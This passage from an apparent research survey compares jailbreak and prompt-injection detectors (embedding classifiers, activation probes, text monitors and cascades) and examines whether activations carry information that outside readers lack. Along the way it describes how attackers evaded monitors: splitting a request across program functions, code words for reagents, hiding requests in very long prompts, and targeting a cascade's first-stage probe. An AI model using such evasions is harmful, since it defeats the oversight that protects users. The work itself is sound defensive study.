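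The forest missed four in five jailbreaks in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot. ToxicChat is a better test of new data than JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny consider the most realistic of these tests. JailbreakHub comes from the same collection of online jailbreaks that supplied most of their training data, and the forest did better on it than on their held-out prompts, so the forest had probably trained on many of the same texts.

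### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Prompt Guard also uses a text encoder, but Meta fine-tuned it, so training changed the encoder's weights as well as the classifier's. This lets the encoder learn distinctions that retrieval training did not teach it. However, training adjusts far more parameters, which raises the risk of overfitting. Each retraining also makes previously stored vectors unusable.

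Galinkin and Sablotny suspected that freezing the encoder had helped their detector, and proposed testing the same encoder both frozen and fine-tuned. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, using BERT, an older encoder, and jailbreaks from largely the same collection. Logistic regression on frozen BERT features had an AUROC of 0.912 and missed 19% of jailbreaks, and even a classifier on word counts did better. A fine-tuned BERT reached 0.997 and missed 1.7%. When the researchers left one jailbreak strategy, such as role play or moral appeals, out of training, the fine-tuned model missed at most 8% of the prompts that used it. The original BERT was not trained for retrieval, so freezing a modern embedding model might hurt detection less.

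*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives evidence for freezing the network rather than fine-tuning it. After fine-tuning on injections hidden in documents, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of harmless Wikipedia texts, and PIGuard, another fine-tuned encoder, flagged 39%. Both had learned to treat Wikipedia text itself as a warning sign. A logistic regression on frozen vectors, with only 4,097 trained values, flagged 0.3% and still caught every attack in Wikipedia text. Those vectors were activations from Llama-3.1-8B, so this detector is an other-model probe, and the result doesn't show that a retrieval embedding would have done as well.

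### Contrastive tuning and prototypes

A fine-tuned encoder can also be used without a trained classifier. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tried this with an MPNet encoder. They trained it on pairs of texts, pulling the vectors together when both texts were harmful or both harmless, and pushing them apart otherwise. They then grouped the harmful vectors into 4 to 12 clusters, took the centre of each as a prototype, and did the same for the harmless vectors.

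For a new text, let $d_h$ be the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ the distance to the nearest harmless one. The score is

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

where $T$ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. With $d_h = 0.2$, $d_b = 0.6$ and $T = 0.5$, the score is 0.69.

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of this rule by 9 to 18 percentage points on four datasets. On WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, accuracy rose from 79% to 94%. The tuned embedding is mostly responsible, because logistic regression on the same vectors was slightly more accurate on WildGuardMix and also more accurate on the other three datasets. The strong performance of a linear classifier after tuning also suggests that Ayub and Majumdar's weak linear results reflect how general encoders arrange texts.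 The advantage of prototypes is that they needed 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples.

Qiu and Li also report AUROCs 0.17 to 0.31 higher than those of Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. But they tuned their encoder on each dataset and used Llama Guard as released.

Qiu and Li's test on multi-turn conversations shows how much results can depend on thresholds. They chose each threshold on complete prompts, then scored conversations after every user turn and blocked any conversation with even one flagged turn. Logistic regression blocked every conversation, including the harmless ones. The prototype rule was 89% accurate and blocked 22% of the harmless conversations. At an earlier stage of fine-tuning, with newly chosen thresholds, logistic regression was more accurate than the prototype rule, so the gap reflects the thresholds more than any advantage of prototypes.

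### Unseen datasets

Most of the scores so far are inflated because the training and test texts come from the same datasets. If one dataset contains only attacks and another only office emails, a classifier can succeed by recognising the dataset. To measure this effect, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained activation probes on all but one of 17 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The AUROC of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Fomin didn't test classifiers on frozen embeddings, but found that text embeddings were more similar within a dataset (0.635 on average) than across datasets (0.545), so these classifiers can also succeed by recognising the dataset.

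Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested frozen embeddings on new datasets by scoring each prompt on its highest similarity to any of 13,811 known English attacks. On SafeGuard, whose attacks mostly follow familiar templates, the AUROC in English was 0.993, and recall was 92% at a 1% false-positive rate. SafeGuard was also easy for Fomin's probe, which reached 96.7% accuracy without training on it. On two more varied datasets, JailbreakBench and Aegis, the AUROC was about 0.62, and recall at the same false-positive rate fell to 23% and 3% respectively. Two other encoders did no better. The method uses only examples of attacks, so a classifier trained on both attacks and harmless prompts might do better with the same embeddings.

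Tuned embeddings also transfer poorly. Qiu and Li trained detectors on each of their four datasets and tested them on the other three. Average accuracy over the 12 combinations was 72% for prototypes and 70% for logistic regression. Without the two combinations in which some test prompts also appeared in the training dataset, the averages fell to 68% and 66%. Over all 12, prototypes flagged 33% of harmless texts and logistic regression flagged 47%. An operator would need labelled examples from their own traffic before relying on either detector.

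Text embeddings did carry over to new datasets in a more modest role, predicting when an existing guardrail is wrong (*CorrectGuard*, 2026). On datasets absent from its training, a small neural network on the embeddings did better than trusting the guardrail, and this held for every guardrail tested. It raised accuracy by 14.4 percentage points for Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, but by only 1.2 points for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Language models given labelled examples in their prompts gained more, between 10 and 26 points, but needed more computation.

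## The case for running both

An operator who can read a model's activations can also read the text, and so can use both a probe and an outside classifier. A linear probe needs almost no extra compute, while a good text monitor needs a lot. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers against weapons-related jailbreaks increased compute costs by 23.7%. This difference favours a cascade, in which the probe scores everything and the monitor checks only what the probe flags. If the two detectors make different mistakes, combining their scores should also work better than using either score alone.

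### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the probe on one text, $c_2$ the cost of running the text monitor, and $f$ the share of texts that the probe flags. The expected cost per text is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

The first term is close to zero even for a probe that reads every layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. If the probe flags 5% of texts and the monitor reads only those, the two together therefore take about a twentieth of the computation needed to run the monitor on every text.

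A false alarm from the probe leads to an extra check and a short delay, not a refusal, so the operator can set a much lower threshold than for a detector that blocks texts. The agent platform described earlier had a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks, and a detector with 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. When that detector ran alone, about 49% of its flags were right. If a probe with a threshold that gives 99% recall at a 5% false-positive rate screens the outputs first, it sends the detector 9,900 attacks and 49,500 harmless outputs, or 5.9% of the traffic. If the two make mistakes independently, the detector then catches 9,405 attacks and flags 495 harmless outputs, so 95% of its flags are right.

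It is optimistic to assume that the detector and the probe make independent errors. If every harmless output that triggers the detector also triggers the probe, all 9,900 false alarms remain, precision stays at about 49%, and the cascade's only benefit is that it saves compute.

The savings depend on how the builder trained the probe. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, estimated the number of second checks for six open models working as agents. At the default threshold, a standard probe would send a median of 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second stage, while a probe trained with better-matched harmless examples would send 74,000. At one second per check, the second stage would take about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the other.

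A cascade also has a weakness that more spending on the second stage can't fix. If the probe misses an attack, the monitor never runs on it. Write $r_1$ for the probe's recall and $r_{2\mid 1}$ for the monitor's recall on the attacks that the probe flags. The recall of the whole system is

$$r = r_1 \, r_{2\mid 1} \le r_1$$

If the monitor only checks prompts that the probe flags, and the probe catches 80% of attacks, the system can catch at most 80%, even with a perfect monitor. An attacker who knows about the probe only has to find prompts that it scores as harmless.

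### Averaging two scores

Averaging the two scores can catch an attack that one detector misses, because a high score from one can outweigh a low score from the other. Suppose an attack scores −2 on the probe and +4 on the monitor, and the threshold for both is zero. The average is +1, so the system flags the attack. A cascade that sends only texts with positive probe scores to the monitor would have missed it. But averaging needs both scores for every text, so each text takes the full $c_1 + c_2$ of compute.

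How much averaging helps depends on how closely the two scores agree. Suppose the detectors are equally good, their scores follow bell curves, and the scores within each class have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging then multiplies the distance between attacks and harmless texts, measured in standard deviations, by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.92 reach 0.96 together if $\rho$ is 0.3, but only about 0.925 if it is 0.9.

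Real systems combine the two methods. Anthropic's production system escalates an exchange when the probe's score passes a threshold, then bases its decision on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the monitor's. A high probe score can therefore catch an attack that the monitor alone would have passed, but the monitor can't catch anything the probe didn't escalate. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and those in between go to a language model, which decides without using the probe's score.

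### How good a cheap first stage can be

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared detectors that need little compute on prompts that sought help with biological weapons. They trained probes on a Claude 3 Sonnet model and fine-tuned smaller models from the same family as text monitors. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts, 2,500 came from red-teamers (people who try to break a system's safeguards) and had drawn a harmful reply from a model. They scored the detectors only over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

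The best linear probes did slightly better than a monitor 2% of the size of the protected model, and worse than a monitor 9% of its size. These probes either took the maximum of a moving average of the token scores, or read the model's activations after a question about whether the prompt was harmful. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest monitor, which was 0.6% of the model's size.

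The researchers also copied the protected model's final layer and retrained it as a classifier. Like a probe, this detector reuses the model's activations, but it is far more complex than a weighted sum. It slightly outperformed a monitor a quarter the size of the protected model, and retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The extra layer adds about 4% to the model's compute, although that figure is illustrative because the real architecture is confidential.

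Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as a first stage before a full-sized monitor cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some of these cascades did slightly better than the full-sized monitor alone, which can happen when the first stage removes many of the monitor's false alarms and few of its correct ones. But the red-teamers had been attacking other classifiers, so these results don't measure how well the cascades resist a direct attack.

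In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose a broader target, which was any conversation, such as a request for medical advice, where a model's reply could have serious consequences. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B using synthetic conversations, then tested them on six other datasets. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes needed about a million times less computation, counting only their own arithmetic.

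At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe's recall was only 43% and the best monitor's was 55%, both too low for either to work alone. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running the probe as a first stage at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where its recall is much higher. By the cost formula, though, escalating that much traffic reduces cost by a factor of only 2.5 to 5.

Their own cascade sends the texts whose probe scores are closest to the median to the monitor, and averages the probe and monitor scores for those texts. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, checking 40% of texts worked as well as checking all of them. This rule suits their test sets, in which half the conversations are high-stakes. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, the median text is harmless, and the rule would mostly send ordinary harmless texts to the monitor.

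### Long inputs

A cascade can't recover what its first stage misses, so if that stage is a probe that fails on one kind of input, harmful inputs of that kind can get past the whole system. Kramár and colleagues found such a failure with long prompts. They trained probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid similar requests among code repositories in much longer prompts. Their harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

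| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores only | 0% | 44% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6% | 0.7% |

Averaging over a prompt this long dilutes a short request almost completely. An attention probe has much the same problem because its weights have to add up to one over the entire prompt. Keeping only the highest token scores finds every attack, but in a prompt that long some harmless token will often score high too. The window probe is a compromise that uses windows of ten tokens, so a single odd token matters less. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations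 no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

### Do the errors differ?

In Google's tests, the window probe and the text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were weak against different attacks. The probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower overall error than either detector alone. Another cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash and still had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

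More direct evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, who used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers to compare a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text monitors, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third the size of the Haiku monitor. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller monitor and almost as many as the Haiku monitor, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku monitor's worked substantially better than using either alone, and better than averaging the two text monitors' scores. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

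The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku monitor's scores than the two text monitors' scores had with each other. Anthropic's summary of the work concludes that the probe picks up things the external classifier can't, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Access to activations isn't the only difference between the probe and the Haiku monitor. The probe also uses a different, larger model, and training the probe didn't change that model's weights. A probe on another large model might make errors that differ just as much from the Haiku monitor's, but the comparison didn't include such a probe.

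McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter monitor that did worse than the probe, and the combination beat both. Adding the probe improved every monitor except the strongest, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probe read that same model's activations, so it may have added nothing either because the monitor was already strong or because the two made similar errors.

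A combined score can rank cases well but still miss many of them at a fixed false-alarm rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) combined activations with text features and reached an AUROC of 0.957 for detecting high-stakes inputs and 0.935 for predicting refusals. With thresholds set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, the same detectors caught 64% and 72% of cases. Gao also calculates that, to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases with no false alarms, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. For a rate below 0.1%, the operator needs at least 2,995.

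### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's first classifiers checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers got around them by splitting a request across the functions of a program, or by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Anthropic replaced these classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce that.

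| System | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text monitors | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text monitor | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

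The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and the cascade formula explains most of that reduction. Let 1 be the compute needed to run the newest text monitor on all traffic. The text-only cascade ran a classifier needing a third as much compute on all traffic and escalated about 10%, so it used $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$. The probe needs almost no compute and escalated 5.5%, so the final system used 0.055. This is about 8 times less than the text-only cascade and 18 times less than running the newest monitor on everything. The rest of the factor of 40 comes from a more efficient monitor and pipeline.

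The evidence on security is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, one that worked on all eight questions. But the lowest rate in the table is based on a single high-risk jailbreak. If the final system were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, red-teamers would have found between one and two on average in the same number of attempts. The results therefore support a large saving without a visible loss of security, but they don't establish that the probe made the system safer.

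The change in refusal rate also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published for the original classifiers to 0.05%. In the table, however, the older design refused only 0.073%, and the text-only cascade refused less often than the system with the probe.

### Systems in use

Anthropic uses the combined system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, and estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. Google has deployed probes that detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini. OpenAI has used a cascade without a probe. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast text classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a monitor that uses more compute runs only if it is.

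Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs across many of its products to detect injections, according to Kale and Vishwanath, who cite the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5. False alarms remain a practical problem even for Anthropic, despite its extensive experience with cascades. It gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives.

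### Where a frozen embedding might fit

The outside stage in the Anthropic and Google systems is a language model, which Anthropic fine-tuned and Google prompted. McKenzie and colleagues tried both fine-tuned and prompted models. None of the three groups tested a classifier on frozen embeddings, so their results support pairing a probe with a strong text monitor but provide little evidence about pairing it with an embedding.

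An external-embedding classifier looks least promising as the second stage, because the harmless texts that reach that stage are the ones that most resemble attacks. An encoder trained for retrieval may give both similar embeddings.

A classifier on external embeddings could be a reasonable first stage, especially for a company that rents a closed model. An encoder the size of EmbeddingGemma (308 million parameters) uses at most about 4% as much compute per token as a monitor with 8 billion. If the classifier escalated 5.5% of traffic, as the probe did, the cascade would use about 9.4% of the compute needed to run the monitor on everything. That is an 11-fold reduction, compared with 18-fold for the probe. We don't know how much traffic the classifier would have to escalate to match a probe's recall.

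The nearest evidence comes from a much simpler text filter. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on word counts in the latest tool output and tested it on applications it had not been trained on. When they set the threshold using the new application's traffic, the filter caught 87% of the injections that had fooled the agent, compared with 74% for their probe. When they kept the threshold from the training applications, the filter caught 38% and the probe 82%. An external text filter that needs little compute can therefore compete as a first stage, provided the operator can recalibrate it for each application.

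An embedding classifier's score could also be averaged with the probe's. The result with the 1-billion-parameter monitor suggests that the classifier wouldn't need to be as accurate as the probe, but its errors would have to be different enough from the probe's. Measuring this difference would require only the two detectors' scores on the same attacks and harmless texts.

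## Whether a model's activations hold information an outside reader cannot get

Anthropic concluded that its probe picks up things an external classifier can't. Taken literally, that is impossible as long as the protected model stays the same:

1. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text alone. Chance enters only when the model picks a token, and that token then becomes part of the text.
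2. A function of the text can't contain more information about a label than the text does.
3. An outside encoder's embedding is also a function of the text.

"Text" here means everything the model has processed, including the system prompt, tool outputs and any reasoning it has written. The second step is the data-processing inequality, given earlier for the layers of an image network. It sets the same upper limit for both detectors and gives no reason to expect one to get closer to that limit than the other.

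In principle, a model's activations can hold all the information in its input text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the encoder BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors. Someone with unlimited computation could then recover the sentence from the vectors, so the two contain exactly the same information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the kind of transformer behind most chat models gives different prompts different last-token vectors, with probability one over random initialisation. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability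 of producing. The paper rules out the first case by giving an example of weights for which the two prompts' vectors differ, and it also shows that ordinary training can't move the weights into the exceptional set.

Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They also recovered exact prompts from one layer's activations by trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduced the observed vector. Rounding a model's numbers to save memory can break the guarantee that different prompts produce different vectors. An external embedding has no such guarantee, and an encoder that cuts off long texts loses information.

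The argument also covers labels that depend on the model, provided there is only one model. Whether Llama will answer a question correctly depends on the question and on Llama's weights, and the weights are the same for every question, so an outside reader could learn the pattern from enough labelled examples. The argument fails only when the weights vary. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets right exactly the 50 that the other gets wrong. In the pooled 200 cases, every question appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, so the question alone cannot predict the label. The activations may tell the cases apart because they come from different models. They might distinguish a lie from an identically worded honest denial in the same way. But an outside reader who knows which model is answering can, in principle, predict the label as well as in the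 single-model case.

### Usable information

Mutual information is a poor guide to detectors because it assumes unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encrypted messages. A message in cipher has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since enough computation would reveal them, but it is worthless to anyone who can't break the cipher. They therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader can actually use, such as all linear classifiers:

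$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to L) = H_{\mathcal V}(L) - H_{\mathcal V}(L \mid X)$$

Here $L$ is the label and $X$ is what the reader receives. $H_{\mathcal V}(L \mid X)$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over all cases, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct label by the predictor in the family $\mathcal V$ that does best when given $X$. $H_{\mathcal V}(L)$ is the same quantity for a predictor that receives nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, $H_{\mathcal V}(L) - H_{\mathcal V}(L \mid X)$ is ordinary mutual information.

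Suppose an agent tries to delete a file and then reports to the user. Let $r$ be 1 if the deletion worked and −1 if it failed, and let $a$ be 1 if the agent reports success and −1 if it reports failure. The report is false when $ra = -1$. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear classifier on $r$ and $a$ gives every report a 50% chance of being false, so it gets zero usable information, even though $r$ and $a$ together determine the label. A linear classifier on a network layer that computes $ra$ gets the full bit.

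It doesn't matter which network does the multiplication. The protected model may have done it to write its report, but another language model could do it while processing the transcript. An encoder could too, if its training had rewarded it.

Training data also matters, because a detector's builder has only a limited number of labels for finding a good predictor. Pimentel and colleagues found this problem when they compared BERT's vectors with fastText embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors can't contain less information about a word's part of speech, yet the estimated information was higher for fastText in 6 of 11 languages. More data or a better probe would have to reverse that result.

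### Public and private information

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model's activations encode about a question into public and private parts. The public part includes things any capable model could work out, such as the topic. The private part reflects the model's own processing, such as whether it retrieved a fact from memory.

A fixed model's activations are a function of the text, so even the private information in them is private only in practice. Suppose a model remembers half of 100,000 facts, in no particular pattern. An outside classifier would need a label for nearly every fact to know which ones the model remembers. But if a single direction in the activations separates facts the model has retrieved from facts it hasn't, a probe could learn that direction from a few hundred labeled examples and use it to classify the rest.

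Activations can also seem to hold exclusive information only because the outside reader received less text. If a probe beats an encoder that receives only the latest email, giving the encoder the rest of the session may remove the probe's advantage.

### Predicting which questions a model will get right

Ashuach and colleagues looked for private information by predicting, from a question alone, whether a model would answer it correctly. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, with 4,000 to 10,000 questions each. MATH (10,000 problems) and GSM1K (1,000) test mathematics.

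The own-activation probe was a logistic regression on the vector at the question's last token. The outside readers were logistic regressions on vectors from the other two language models or from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model of similar size. Every classifier was trained to predict the target model's results, so a probe on Llama's activations could learn to predict Qwen's mistakes. The researchers took vectors from every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over layers. They describe this procedure for all the networks, so the embedding model mostly supplied intermediate activations rather than finished embeddings.

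On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no reliable advantage over outside readers. For factual questions, they did slightly better than the embedding model, but for two of the three target models they did no better than a probe on another language model. They did do better for the third, Gemma, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' results, so they may simply represent the questions better. In mathematics, the embedding model and the probe on another language model both did as well as the probes on the model's own activations.

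*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reported that language models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. A predictor built on one language model and trained on the results of many was as good at predicting other models' correctness as its own, and it outperformed models trained to predict only their own correctness.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide private information because models tend to succeed on the same questions. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose Llama's activations perfectly reveal whether Llama will recall a fact but contain nothing specific to Qwen. A probe on those activations would still predict Qwen's result correctly about 80% of the time. Qwen's own probe would then appear to have no advantage, because Llama's private information would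 substitute for Qwen's.

### The disagreement subset

To remove this effect, the researchers tested each pair of models only on questions that one got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, Llama's success is no longer a useful proxy for Qwen's.

The researchers trained the probes on all questions and restricted only the testing to this subset, where Qwen is right exactly when Llama is wrong. Training on the subset would have ruined the test, because a probe on Llama's activations could learn to predict Llama's result and reverse it. That probe would predict Qwen's results well without having found any information about Qwen itself.

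Probes trained on a model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions, which was statistically significant for all three models on all three datasets. The advantage was also significant when the probes were small neural networks instead of logistic regressions. The probes still had no advantage in mathematics.

The table comes from a harder version of the test, which added Qwen3-32B as both a target and an outside reader. Each entry is the AUROC of the probe on the target's own activations minus the AUROC of the best probe on another language model, first on all questions and then on the disagreement subset.

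| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.018 / +0.034 | +0.021 / +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 / +0.032 | 0.000 / +0.018 | −0.012 / +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 / +0.016 | −0.010 / +0.015 | −0.007 / +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 / 0.000 | −0.010 / +0.022 | −0.006 / +0.015 |

On the disagreement subset, the differences are significant for all four targets on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but only for Llama on Mintaka. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the room left for improvement. Together, the two figures imply that the own probes' AUROC on these questions is roughly 0.50 to 0.57 for the three smaller models. The own probes therefore have some private information here, but too little to make them good detectors.

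The subset also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe on Llama's activations that learned to use Llama's recall as a proxy for Qwen's will be misled, because the proxy is wrong on every question in the subset. The gap is therefore reasonable evidence that private signals exist, since without a private signal there would be no such proxy to mislead the probe. For the same reason, the gap is a bad estimate of what an operator would gain from access to activations. The full test sets give a better estimate, and the gain on them was close to zero.

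The layers where the advantage appears are consistent with memory retrieval. On factual tasks, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the final layers. On MATH, it stayed near zero at all depths. On GSM1K, the outside probes did better at most depths, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, so the estimates are noisy.

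Even in the factual tasks, much of the signal was available to an outside reader. Probes kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka, and about 75% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, when the target model was given only the names and nouns from each question. A question about an obscure person is hard for most models, and any reader can judge that from the name.

The disagreement test compares only language models, because the embedding model doesn't answer questions and so can't disagree with a target's answer. For external embeddings, the study reports only results on the full set, where probes on the target's own activations had a small advantage in factual recall and none in mathematics.

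### A weak encoder and a strong outside reader

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (September 2026) showed in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how much a result can depend on the choice of outside reader. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, although only half were valid. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually an added or removed negation.

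The probe was trained on problems with 29 logical structures and tested on problems with a 30th. Each structure was held out in turn, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising a structure. The table compares the probe with other ways of predicting whether a conclusion was valid.

| Reader | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a larger model from another family | 0.990 |
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B itself | 0.964 |
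| Qwen3-0.6B's preference for "YES" over "NO" | 0.887 |
| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| Frozen text encoder with 768 numbers | 0.642 |
| Qwen3-0.6B's answers | 0.500 |

(The paper describes the Phi probe as trained on Qwen "structures" and applied to Phi's activations. This presumably means that it trained on the same logical structures, since the two models' vectors differ in length.)

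The text alone determines validity, and another model's activations predicted it even better than the model's own. The own probe's lead over the frozen encoder, 0.964 against 0.642, is therefore not strong evidence for private information. The encoder did badly because its embedding had lost most of what matters for validity, or had stored it in a form that a simple classifier couldn't use. Even counting shared words worked better. When an own-activation probe beats a weak encoder, the result may show only that a language model captures more of the information in the text than the encoder does.

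The method in the third row of the table requires less access to the model than a probe does. Before picking a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES". This margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero in all 1,200 cases, so the model always answered "YES". Raising the threshold above zero increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Much of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore available to anyone who could obtain the model's output scores, which some commercial interfaces provide. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for this model and only 0.010 and 0.008 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

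Logic also did not account for all of the probe's success. A probe on the same model still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, because an altered sentence is often less plausible in itself. This probe reached 0.933 for conclusions with an added negation. The premises mattered much more when the altered conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped. In those cases, the full probe scored 0.915 and the probe without premises scored 0.592.

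A second task removed such clues. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and the candidate answer gave its final position. On paths of four to six moves, the probe's AUROC was only 0.581. The text determines the answer, so a few lines of code that add up the moves would get every case right. The activations may in principle contain the same information, but the model hadn't computed the sum in a form that a linear probe could find.

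Villuri and colleagues also tested the more common arrangement, in which the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. A classifier using ten surface features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, scored higher than the probe. With labels based on keywords, the classifier scored 0.870 on new structures and the probe scored 0.856. With more careful labels from two language-model judges applying a strict standard, the classifier scored 0.947 on a 4-billion-parameter model's answers and the probe scored 0.818. Combining the two did not improve the results. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which any outside reader could notice.

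### Evidence from explanations

Two other studies of private information reach different conclusions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations help predict how an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

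An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would matter. Some versions of the agent could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words. None of them did better than the version without a tool. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. These tools are general-purpose, though, and a probe trained on labelled edits might have extracted more.

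The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to make such predictions, each about its own behaviour and the other's. A model trained on its own behaviour predicted it no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

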